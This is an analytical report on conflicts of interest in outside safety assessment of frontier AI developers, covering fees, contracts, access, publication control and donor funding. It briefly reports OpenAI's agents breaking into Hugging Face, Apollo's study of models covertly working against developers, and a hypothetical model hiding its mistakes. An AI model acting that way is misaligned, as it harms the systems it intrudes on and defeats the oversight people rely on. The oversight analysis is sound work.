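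Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that a few days earlier Accenture had also announced a partnership with OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. Accenture therefore has less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI than an exclusive partner would, but a general loss of confidence in AI would hurt its business with both.

The case for the agreement rests on speed and scale. A pooled fund would need contributors, rules and a governing body before any assessor that relied on it could start work. Anthropic found and announced a paid assessor within a week of Amodei's promise. Accenture has about 799,000 staff, and its Faculty business already tests models for some leading developers. Few Accenture employees know how to assess a frontier model, but a company of this size can recruit, train and manage teams at several developers at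 once, which a non-profit with a few dozen staff would find difficult.

Critics have focused on who is paying whom. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic had hired its largest Claude Code customer while acknowledging that this was not how funding should work, and that no standards yet governed what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Three days before the announcement, The Tribune's opinion article *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* had asked how these evaluators would be selected. Anthropic chose this one itself, and experts told Reuters in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that this power to choose raises doubts about independence.

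On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 researchers and practitioners, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on embedded evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that study or assess AI, organised the letter. Under the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an evaluation organisation must meet at least three financial conditions: frontier developers must not own or govern it, it must have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and it must accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

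Accenture would have difficulty meeting the second condition. It planned to train about 30,000 people on Claude and made Anthropic one of its select strategic partners, which suggests it expects the relationship to matter, although it could argue that its Claude business is insignificant beside $70 billion of revenue. The Forum's members also have an interest in the rule, since excluding large consultancies would leave more of the work to specialists like them. That is a reason to examine the rule carefully, but similar limits already apply to accountants.

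### For-profit assessors and their investors

A specialist firm may depend more on developers as customers, though it has no large consulting business to protect. Vals AI, founded in 2024, tests models on tasks from law, finance and software development, and also covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and mental health. Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that Vals AI had raised $40 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its revenue was eight times the 2025 level, and its staff had grown from 8 to 25 in less than a year. CNBC later put the number of staff at about 30.

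Developers pay Vals to test their models. Its co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares them to students who pay the College Board, an American non-profit, to sit the SAT university entrance exam. Like an exam board, Vals keeps its questions private, so developers can't train their models on the answers. But the College Board has so many customers that it loses almost nothing if one of them is unhappy with a score. Only a handful of companies build leading models, so Vals has much more to lose if one of them is unhappy.

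Public rankings give Vals some protection from this pressure. On 6 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the main index on Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* with 68.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra with 63.1%. If Vals inflated one company's score, the others would have good reason to complain. They would have less reason to object if Vals chose tests that made all their models look good. A private safety review lacks this check because the reviewer can declare a model acceptable without comparing it with anyone else's.

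Vals also serves businesses, which use its scores to choose models, and has started a separate programme for American federal agencies. These users want accurate results, and the more of Vals's income comes from them, the less a dissatisfied developer can hurt it. But Krishnan also promotes the tests to developers as a way to find and correct weaknesses. If a developer uses paid test results to improve a model, and Vals then scores the new version on similar tasks, part of the higher score may reflect preparation for Vals's tests rather than general improvement.

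Venture capital at first makes an assessor less dependent on customers. If each of Vals's 30 employees costs $400,000 a year, again an assumed figure, $40 million would support the firm for more than three years without any sales. But investors expect growth, which can make losing a customer more damaging. If they value a company at 20 times its annual revenue, losing a customer that pays $1 million a year reduces its value on paper by $20 million. A non-profit that lost the same customer would need to replace $1 million a year in income.

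The investors may also own part of the companies under assessment. Andreessen Horowitz led a 2023 funding round for Mistral, a French developer whose models Vals tests. This doesn't show that the investor has influenced a score, but a serious finding about a company can help the assessor's reputation while reducing the value of the investor's stake in that company. The investor may also gain from a harsh report on one of that company's competitors.

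### What a ban on contingent fees leaves open

Suppose a developer offers $1 million for an assessment and another $200,000 if the report clears the model in time for launch. The extra $200,000 is a contingent fee, which both OpenAI's policy and the Forum's letter prohibit. The letter also prohibits any "other reward", so a developer could not promise free model use or a second contract in return for a favourable result.

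However, an assessor can hope for a second contract without anyone promising it. Let *m* be the assessor's profit on each contract. After a favourable report, the developer renews with probability *r*, and after a critical one with the lower probability *k*. Suppose that each later contract also leads to another with probability *r*. Winning the next contract is then worth *m/(1 − r)* on average, because it brings the chance of further ones. Writing a critical report now costs the assessor an average of

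*(r − k) × m/(1 − r)*.

In an invented example, an assessor makes a $300,000 profit on each contract and has a 90% chance of renewal after a favourable report, but 60% after a critical one. Winning the next contract is worth $3 million, counting expected profit from later renewals, so a critical report costs the assessor an expected $900,000, three times the profit on the current job. Making the current fee unconditional doesn't change this loss, because the fee isn't part of the formula. Koivula and Tlaie warned in 2025 about assessors that rely on repeat contracts from one company.

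Under the formula, repeat business does no harm if a developer is just as likely to rehire a critical assessor as a favourable one, because *r* then equals *k* and the assessor loses no future income by being honest. A developer that needs to convince sceptical customers might even prefer an assessor known for criticism. Nobody has published renewal rates for AI assessors, so the difference between *r* and *k* is unknown. However, NPR found that outside evaluators have a lopsided relationship with the companies and no uniform rules to support them.

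The prospect of future access to models can influence an assessor that charges nothing, much as the prospect of future profit can influence one that charges a fee. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the Forum's standard for the minimum operating conditions of independent AI evaluations, has no way to stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

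A complete ban on contingent pay could also rule out some useful incentives. Companies often pay security researchers a bounty for each flaw they find. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors could earn the bonus for accuracy whether or not the plant had passed. Both payments depend on findings in some sense, but neither gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. A rule aimed only at leniency would prohibit only payments that rise with a favourable result.

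### Payment dates, contract length and dismissal

A developer that pays after seeing the report can use even an unconditional fee as leverage, by disputing the invoice, demanding more revisions or refusing to accept the work as complete. Payment in advance removes this leverage, but also the developer's easiest remedy for careless work. The parties might therefore prefer to have a third party hold the money and release it on delivery, whatever the report concludes. Under either arrangement, the developer still decides whether to hire the assessor again.

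A multi-year contract postpones that decision. An assessor with four years left can publish criticism knowing it can still pay its staff, and the developer may have corrected the fault before renewal comes up. The pressure returns near the end of the contract, when more money depends on a single decision. If the contract in the earlier example lasted five years and earned $1.5 million in total, the same fall in the chance of renewal would cost $4.5 million. The five-year period in the Accenture announcement refers to the companies' investment plans and does not establish that Accenture has a five-year contract.

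A long contract protects an assessor only if the developer can't end it early. If a developer can cancel a five-year agreement at 30 days' notice, the assessor has about one month of security. A limit on termination could allow dismissal only for stated reasons, such as a security breach, and require an outside body to confirm them. This would stop a developer from dismissing an assessor over an unwelcome draft. A milder rule would require the developer to announce the dismissal, as American public companies must when they change auditors. Those companies must also disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor. Even a developer that cannot dismiss its assessor can still answer its questions slowly or assign it less important work.

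Developers can also apply pressure before signing a contract, by comparing the tests that several assessors propose and hiring the one with the narrowest plan. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. If every assessor had to ask for the same minimum access and cover the same risks, none could win work by asking for less. But a developer that chooses its own assessor could still pick one because it has been lenient in the past.

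### Limits on dependence, ownership and other business

Capping the share of an assessor's revenue that comes from any one client limits how much income a single developer can threaten to withdraw. An Australian auditing standard suggested a 15% cap, but that figure would be difficult to apply to frontier AI. If all six companies that signed the White House accord in September hired an assessor with a $10 million budget, it could take at most $1.5 million from each, or $9 million in total, and would have to raise the last $1 million elsewhere. With only one developer as a client, it would need $8.5 million of other income to take $1.5 million from that developer.

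Developers' concerns about trade secrets could make it even harder for assessors to diversify. Reuters reported in October that negotiators were discussing whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the restriction applied to individuals, an assessor could serve two developers with separate teams. METR has six people at Anthropic, so a second team of that size would take the total to 12, from a staff that Brundage and colleagues put at 21 to 50 in January. If the restriction applied to whole organisations, each embedded assessor would have only one frontier developer as a client, and a revenue cap would require most of its money to come from elsewhere.

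The cap would hardly matter for a large consultancy. Accenture could accept more than $10 billion a year from Anthropic before reaching 15% of its revenue. But the report's writers work for Faculty, whose managers may depend on the Anthropic contract far more than Accenture does. A cap would therefore need to apply to the unit that does the assessment. Accounting researchers examine local audit offices as well as whole firms for the same reason.

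Restrictions on ownership have to cover assessors' staff as well as developers. The Forum's letter excludes assessors that frontier developers own or govern, so a developer cannot set up its own. But an assessor's staff may own shares in the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking valuations of around $1 trillion. An early employee who kept 0.01% of a company worth that much and later joined an assessor would hold $100 million in shares, and would lose $1 million if a critical report lowered the share price by 1%. Fee terms can do little against an interest of that size. The staff member would have to sell the shares or stay out of the assessment.

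Bans on shareholding are also hard to apply to everyone whose interests could affect an assessment. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 is lenient about family and friends and lets an assessor's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also notes that it requires assessors to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under assessment but does not expressly forbid control by one. Bak-Coleman openly opposes the Forum's approach, but each gap he identifies could plausibly let an owner or relative profit from a particular finding.

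A ban on assessors selling other services to the developers they assess, modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley restrictions, would prevent a developer from rewarding a lenient report with consulting work or threatening to cancel it after a critical one. The benefit is uncertain, because research on accountants found little sign that consulting fees made their opinions more lenient. That research may not apply to a case like Accenture's, since accounting firms don't usually build a business on reselling an audit client's main product. A rule for such cases would need to cover the assessor's purchases from the developer and their joint sales to third parties, as well as services sold to the developer.

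A drawback of such a ban is that the firms with the most people and experience in large organisations often already work for developers or use their models. If the rule excluded them all, developers would have to share a small number of specialist organisations, some with only a few dozen staff. A compromise would be to let large firms supply people and equipment while an organisation without commercial ties designs the tests and writes the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting as ways to fill gaps in expertise, and these could also divide the work this way.

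### People who change sides

Even if an assessor has no financial ties to a developer, its staff may hope to work there. Developers pay well, and embedded assessors work alongside the people who make hiring decisions. A cooling-off period bars people from moving between the two for a set time. Brundage and colleagues recommend such periods in both directions, because former employees of a developer may be reluctant to criticise old colleagues or decisions they helped to make.

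Many people in the field have already made such moves. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questions the independence of Guidelight and gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs it. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity. People also move between assessors. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Connections between assessors make them less likely to criticise each other's work publicly, though they don't give either assessor a reason to favour a developer.

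According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his hypothetical example, a founder of an AI developer gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an assessment organisation with money from their father's charity. During an assessment, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus shares to replace those he gave away. He technically owns no part of the company while he writes the report.

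A pending offer is probably the easiest of these to control. Staff could report any job discussions with the developer and step away from the assessment until those discussions ended. A longer ban on working for the developer, for example two years, would also discourage people from writing lenient reports in the hope of a later offer. But it would restrict specialists' careers in a field of a few hundred people, and some of the best candidates would refuse to become assessors. It would also do nothing about assessors who share the developer's view of which risks deserve attention.

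### Rotation and disclosure

Rotation requires a developer to change its assessor after a set period. An assessor whose contract can't be renewed doesn't lose repeat business from that client by writing a critical report. A new assessor may also question decisions that the old one had stopped noticing. But the old assessor still needs work, and its next client will probably be another frontier developer that has read its last report.

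Rotation alone did not make audits reliable in Gujarat, which had a three-year limit. Rotation also loses knowledge, because an embedded team may take months to understand how a developer trains and approves its models, and few other organisations could replace it. Changing the individuals every few years while keeping the same organisation would preserve more of that knowledge, but the organisation would still have a financial interest in keeping its contract.

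The letter's signatories propose a different check, in which each developer embeds several organisations and lets them say publicly where their conclusions differ. An assessor that softened a finding would then risk being contradicted by another team with similar access. ITPro reported that Anthropic expects developers to use several assessors at once. The check is weaker if the developer chooses all of them, or if each examines a different risk.

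All these terms depend on disclosure, since outsiders cannot judge a contract they know nothing about. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to be required to disclose their financial relationships, and the AI Evaluator Forum asks embedded evaluators to be open about the terms of each evaluation. But disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest. Accenture and Anthropic publicised their business partnership months before the assessment began, and readers who know about it still can't tell whether it has affected a finding.

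Companies can also disclose that a conflict exists without revealing its size. In September 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said developers and assessors should disclose conflicts, but the contract extracts it published in 2025 treat the agreement's terms as confidential. To estimate what an assessor would lose by publishing unfavorable findings, an outsider would need to know the fee, its share of the assessor's income, the notice period, the renewal date and any other business the assessor does with the developer.

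## Access, free model use and permission to publish

An assessor that refuses a developer's money still needs access to the developer's models. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have given METR access and tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for model use. Any of these companies could decline to provide them for its next model.

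### What a developer can withhold

Free model use can save an assessor a lot of money. A test that runs 200 tasks ten times each, using 5 million tokens per run, would cost $100,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. A donor could cover that bill, but only the developer can provide access to a model before it goes on sale, a version without safeguards, or records of how the model was trained. Even a well-funded assessor may therefore need the developer's goodwill.

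METR lists 15 model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. Nine of the partnership reports covered at least one OpenAI model. If OpenAI had stopped cooperating, METR could still have tested those models after release, but with less information and too late to affect the launch.

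Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member who works on AI auditing laws, says assessors have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). She asked what they were leaving out of their reports to keep their access and contracts.

Her account is second-hand and she names no assessor, but METR and Redwood Research have said something similar on the record. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from both organisations examine its internal records. Reuters reported in October that the researchers had edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.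 But they also said that their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting had been shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

This shows that concern about future access can affect a report, but not that this report misled anyone. The concern also went beyond the two organisations' own interests. If a harsh report makes developers less willing to admit any outsider, even a financially independent assessor that cares only about safety may soften its language to protect the work of others.

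A developer can also restrict access without refusing it. OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on site, which became six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, and nothing suggests it withheld the transcripts deliberately. But an assessor that hasn't noticed a gap can't ask the developer to fill it, and one with a fixed deadline might have to publish without the missing records.

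### Who approves the report

The contract extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 allow an assessor to publish its work for research or education if the use is not commercial, the publication discloses no confidential information without advance permission, and OpenAI reviews and approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. An assessor that finds a dangerous ability in an early model therefore needs OpenAI's permission to tell the public about it before launch.

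Another, less restrictive extract ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial findings about publicly available models without written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the extracts do not limit its approval to those grounds.

A contract can give a developer more power over what an assessor publishes than the developer uses. METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR said it did not change its conclusions or tone in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat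 the evaluation as robust formal oversight, though it supported the arrangement as a way to try out methods.

### The terms compared

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic described a more varied system with three tiers of access, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. METR is in the highest tier and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table compares the published terms.

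| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Control over publication | May the assessor describe redactions? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI contract extracts, November 2025 | Mostly models ready for release; deeper access if needed | Not stated | OpenAI approves publications in writing | Not stated | OpenAI offers cash or free model use; some assessors decline |
| Anthropic first tier (SecureBio), October 2026 | Narrow investigations | Not stated | Anthropic approves publications | Not stated | Undisclosed |
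| Anthropic second tier, October 2026 | More information than the first tier | Not stated | Anthropic may redact but not veto | Yes | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic third tier (METR), October 2026 | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Not stated | Anthropic may redact narrow categories but not veto | Yes | None: METR declines payment |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | Agreed models, code and data; approved staff | Four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Yes, including their effect on conclusions | Undisclosed |
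| OpenAI and METR, November 2026 | Model versions and records from one large training run | Not stated | OpenAI redacts confidential information | Whether OpenAI made major redactions, under its general practice | None: METR declines payment |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | Not stated | OpenAI redacts confidential information | As for METR | Undisclosed |
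| OpenAI and Goodfire, November 2026 | Internal workings of models, including during training | Not stated | OpenAI redacts confidential information | As for METR | Undisclosed |

Press accounts of these agreements give no payment terms for SecureBio, Apollo Research, Transluce or Goodfire. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to offer to pay all its outside assessors, so some of the three organizations here that work with it may receive money or free model use. The public can't tell how much any of the three would lose if OpenAI ended the relationship.

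METR takes no fee but had the broadest publication rights at Anthropic. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, had more limited access and publication rights in October because its work was at an early stage. However, METR could not continue the same work if Anthropic withdrew the office space, equipment and access to internal tools it provides.

### How far Anthropic has kept its promise

On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised to bring in outside evaluators and said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' sources said both companies were seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. One source said Anthropic's talks with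 some assessors had changed by 8 October.

The METR agreement followed a week later and comes close to Amodei's promise, because Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This discourages Anthropic from hiding an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret, since METR could publicly disagree.

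The first tier does not fulfil the promise. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. If a favourable review appears, readers will not know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one. Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports by new assessors while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company.

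Anthropic has also said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review. There are good reasons to extend trust gradually, but the plan gives SecureBio an incentive to keep Anthropic satisfied. Anthropic could reduce that incentive by publishing the conditions for expanding access and publication rights in advance, and by basing them on competence and care with confidential information.

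Anthropic compares its system to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, though according to Clubic the company calls the comparison imperfect. One major difference is that regulators decide when bank examiners arrive and leave, while METR works at Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports, but it could decline to renew the arrangement.

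### How far OpenAI has kept its promise

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's offer of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Outside testers often receive only the finished model, so this is considerably more access. But it is still less than an ordinary safety employee has, mainly because OpenAI decides which staff each assessor can talk to and which materials they can use.

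Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they can examine only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. They can suggest staff to speak to, but OpenAI chooses. If other employees approach them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

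Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also said none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Employees can tell an assessor which questions it has missed, and their messages may show disagreements that are left out of a finished safety document. An assessor limited to approved documents and people is more likely to repeat the developer's own view of the risks.

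METR's scope is also narrower than it wanted. In October, it proposed that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be less extensive than this. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but this point rests on OpenAI's own footnote. METR can still set its own priorities and decide which experiments to run within the chosen training run.

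Goodfire's role looks more like ordinary contracting. Its analysis is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to find and correct faults during training, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI could try to buy it again.

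The Apollo agreement's publication terms come closer to what OpenAI promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, but it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

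OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Its announcement presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which does not specify how companies should arrange independent assessments. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the agreements plausibly meet the accord, but he concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's promise, which the announcement didn't mention.

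### The dispute over three dismissals

Access to employees was already in dispute before these agreements. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the three researchers' claim that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders.

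Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. The three warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly, and feared that OpenAI would retreat from its promise on outside assessors.

OpenAI gave a different account. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also described a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter had mentioned. They denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said many OpenAI researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. The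 company declined to give more detail, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

The published statements do not show which account is correct. Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors announced in November. Korbak said the agreements with those assessors confirmed his wider concern, because OpenAI had quietly abandoned employee-level access.

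The dispute matters to assessors even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know what the company permits may avoid an assessor altogether, and the assessor would miss what that person knows. Clear rules on what staff may share would protect both sides. Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories.

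### Which restrictions the developers' reasons justify

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Customers have not agreed to let assessors read their data, and information about a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. Details of training and computing power are valuable to competitors. Because assessors may work for several developers, Anthropic fears that information about its models' architecture could leak to rivals.

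These reasons justify narrow redactions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic made five redactions. It said four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR (2026) noted that one of the four covered commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It judged that disclosure would have harmed Anthropic in all five cases without greatly improving public understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about one. Readers could see where the redactions were and read the opinion of an outside reviewer who knew what had been removed.

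The right to comment on redactions does not cover evidence that a developer leaves out of its public report. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but only summarised them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out. A developer could therefore have no contested redactions and still keep most of the evidence private. A stronger rule would let assessors describe any important omission, whether or not the developer calls it a redaction.

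Confidentiality is a much weaker reason to let a company approve a whole report than to let it remove specific details. A company can protect a trade secret by removing the sentence that contains it, without deciding whether readers may learn that the assessor found its safeguards inadequate. Anthropic's agreement with METR already separates the power to remove confidential information from the power to approve findings. New assessors may make more mistakes or fail to recognise a secret, but Anthropic could handle that by checking drafts for confidential details and publishing a reply to any errors.

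Sometimes a conclusion is hard to explain without revealing a developer's secret. Suppose a model hides its mistakes because of a training method that the developer considers valuable. The assessor could report, without describing the method, that training made the problem worse. Outside researchers could not check that claim, but a second assessor with the same access could.

Security can justify making assessors work on company equipment and preventing them from taking files away, but it doesn't justify controlling what they conclude. METR disclosed in its *Updates* on 31 August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its online systems. METR believed that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but the attacks show why a developer might not want unreleased models or training records on an assessor's own computers.

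Developers can also limit leaks to competitors without barring an assessor from working for anyone else. METR's team at Anthropic works separately, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Reuters reported that negotiators had discussed having company employees observe assessors. An observer might catch someone copying a secret, but employees would probably speak less freely about a safety problem with an observer present. In its October proposal, METR asked for private interviews with staff for assessments of this kind.

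Developers have some justification for using approved lists of employees, since most staff don't know what an assessor may see and a few handle information unrelated to safety. But a list drawn up by the developer can also exclude people who disagree with its safety claims. A better arrangement would let assessors approach anyone in relevant teams and require the developer to give a reason for each refusal. OpenAI's requirement to confirm employees' statements prevents Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding as fact, but it may also keep a true statement out of the report if only employees know about the problem.

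Assessors can make some of this control visible by publishing their drafts. For Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) released both its original review and an updated one in May, each with an appendix on the review process and the differences between the versions. Readers could then compare METR's first judgment with its later one. But if a contract requires the developer to approve every publication, the developer could block the first version.

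## Assessment paid for by donors

An assessor that relies on donations has no developer contract to lose when it publishes bad news. METR, the best-known example in AI, gets almost all its money from donations, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments. But donors have their own interests, and critics say METR's funding and staff tie it too closely to Anthropic, one of the companies it assesses.

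### How METR keeps developers' money out

METR says on its website that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies", and its tax filing for 2024 is consistent with that. *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, ProPublica's summary of the filing, lists contributions of $13,603,035, or 99.7% of revenue. The rest came from investments, and METR reported no income from services. A developer's fee for testing a model would normally count as service income, so METR apparently didn't charge for its work that year. The figures don't identify the contributors or show whether any of them had ties to a developer.

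METR names many of its donors, including the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, and large American foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street also give. Some money comes through pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, or on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR also lists the UK AI Security Institute as a supporter and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

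The list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell which donor METR depends on most. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels for sorting sensitive information, from public to "internally siloed", which cover funding as well as access to unreleased models. This policy limits what outsiders can check, though donors may have good reasons for wanting privacy.

METR also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to its *Why donate?*. The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through donor-advised funds. The donor gives money or shares to a charity that runs the fund, then recommends where the charity should send the money. Legally the charity makes the grant, so a rule covering only gifts made by employees would let an Anthropic researcher support METR through such a fund. The wording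 does not mention former employees, who may still own shares in the company they left.

METR's rule used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to donations from developers' staff, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under that limit, METR could have taken almost $6.8 million of its 2024 contributions from people who worked for the companies it assesses. Under the stricter rule, METR loses some willing donors, many of whom understand its work unusually well.

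METR refuses support from developers, with the main exception of free model use. It describes the free tokens it receives as "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In the same appeal, it gave free model access as an example of its conflicting incentives. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes an exchange in which companies provide computing credits and METR helps test their models. METR doesn't give the tokens' cash value on its website, so donors can't tell how much more they would have to give if a developer stopped supplying them.

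### Income and commitments

In October 2024, the Audacious Project helped raise about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND to develop and use tests for dangerous AI abilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That is more than all the contributions METR recorded in 2024, so METR cannot have counted the whole sum as income that year.

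METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries, and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at the same rate of spending. A year later it was still looking for money. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work (measuring capabilities, assessing risks and studying how to monitor AI systems) could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million altogether.

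The $71 million that METR announced on 14 August 2026 is almost five times that amount. Donors had committed the money over the previous six months, but donors often pay commitments in instalments. METR would receive about $24 million a year if the payments were spread over three years, or about $14 million a year over five, which is little more than it received in contributions in 2024.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled the $71 million and described METR as having annualised commitments of $142 million. That figure is a misleading guide to METR's budget because it assumes donors will pledge as much every six months. The next tax filings will be a better guide to METR's income, although a large multi-year grant can make one year's income look unusually high.

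Larger donations have already helped METR hire. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits donors' support and strong interest from candidates for its success in recruiting an experienced chief operating officer and researchers from leading doctoral programmes. METR also gave permanent jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors. Multi-year commitments from donors make such hiring safer, because METR will still have to pay these people after current projects end.

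### AVERI's less restrictive policy

AVERI also refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, but it has taken money from some of their other employees. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before leaving in 2024, launched the institute in January 2026. By then it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the donors included employees of leading AI companies, the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

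Brundage presented the employees' donations as a point in AVERI's favour. He called the donors "people who know where the bodies are buried" and said they wanted more accountability. Their willingness to pay for outside scrutiny suggests that some insiders think their employers need it. But the donors may own shares that would lose value after a damaging audit.

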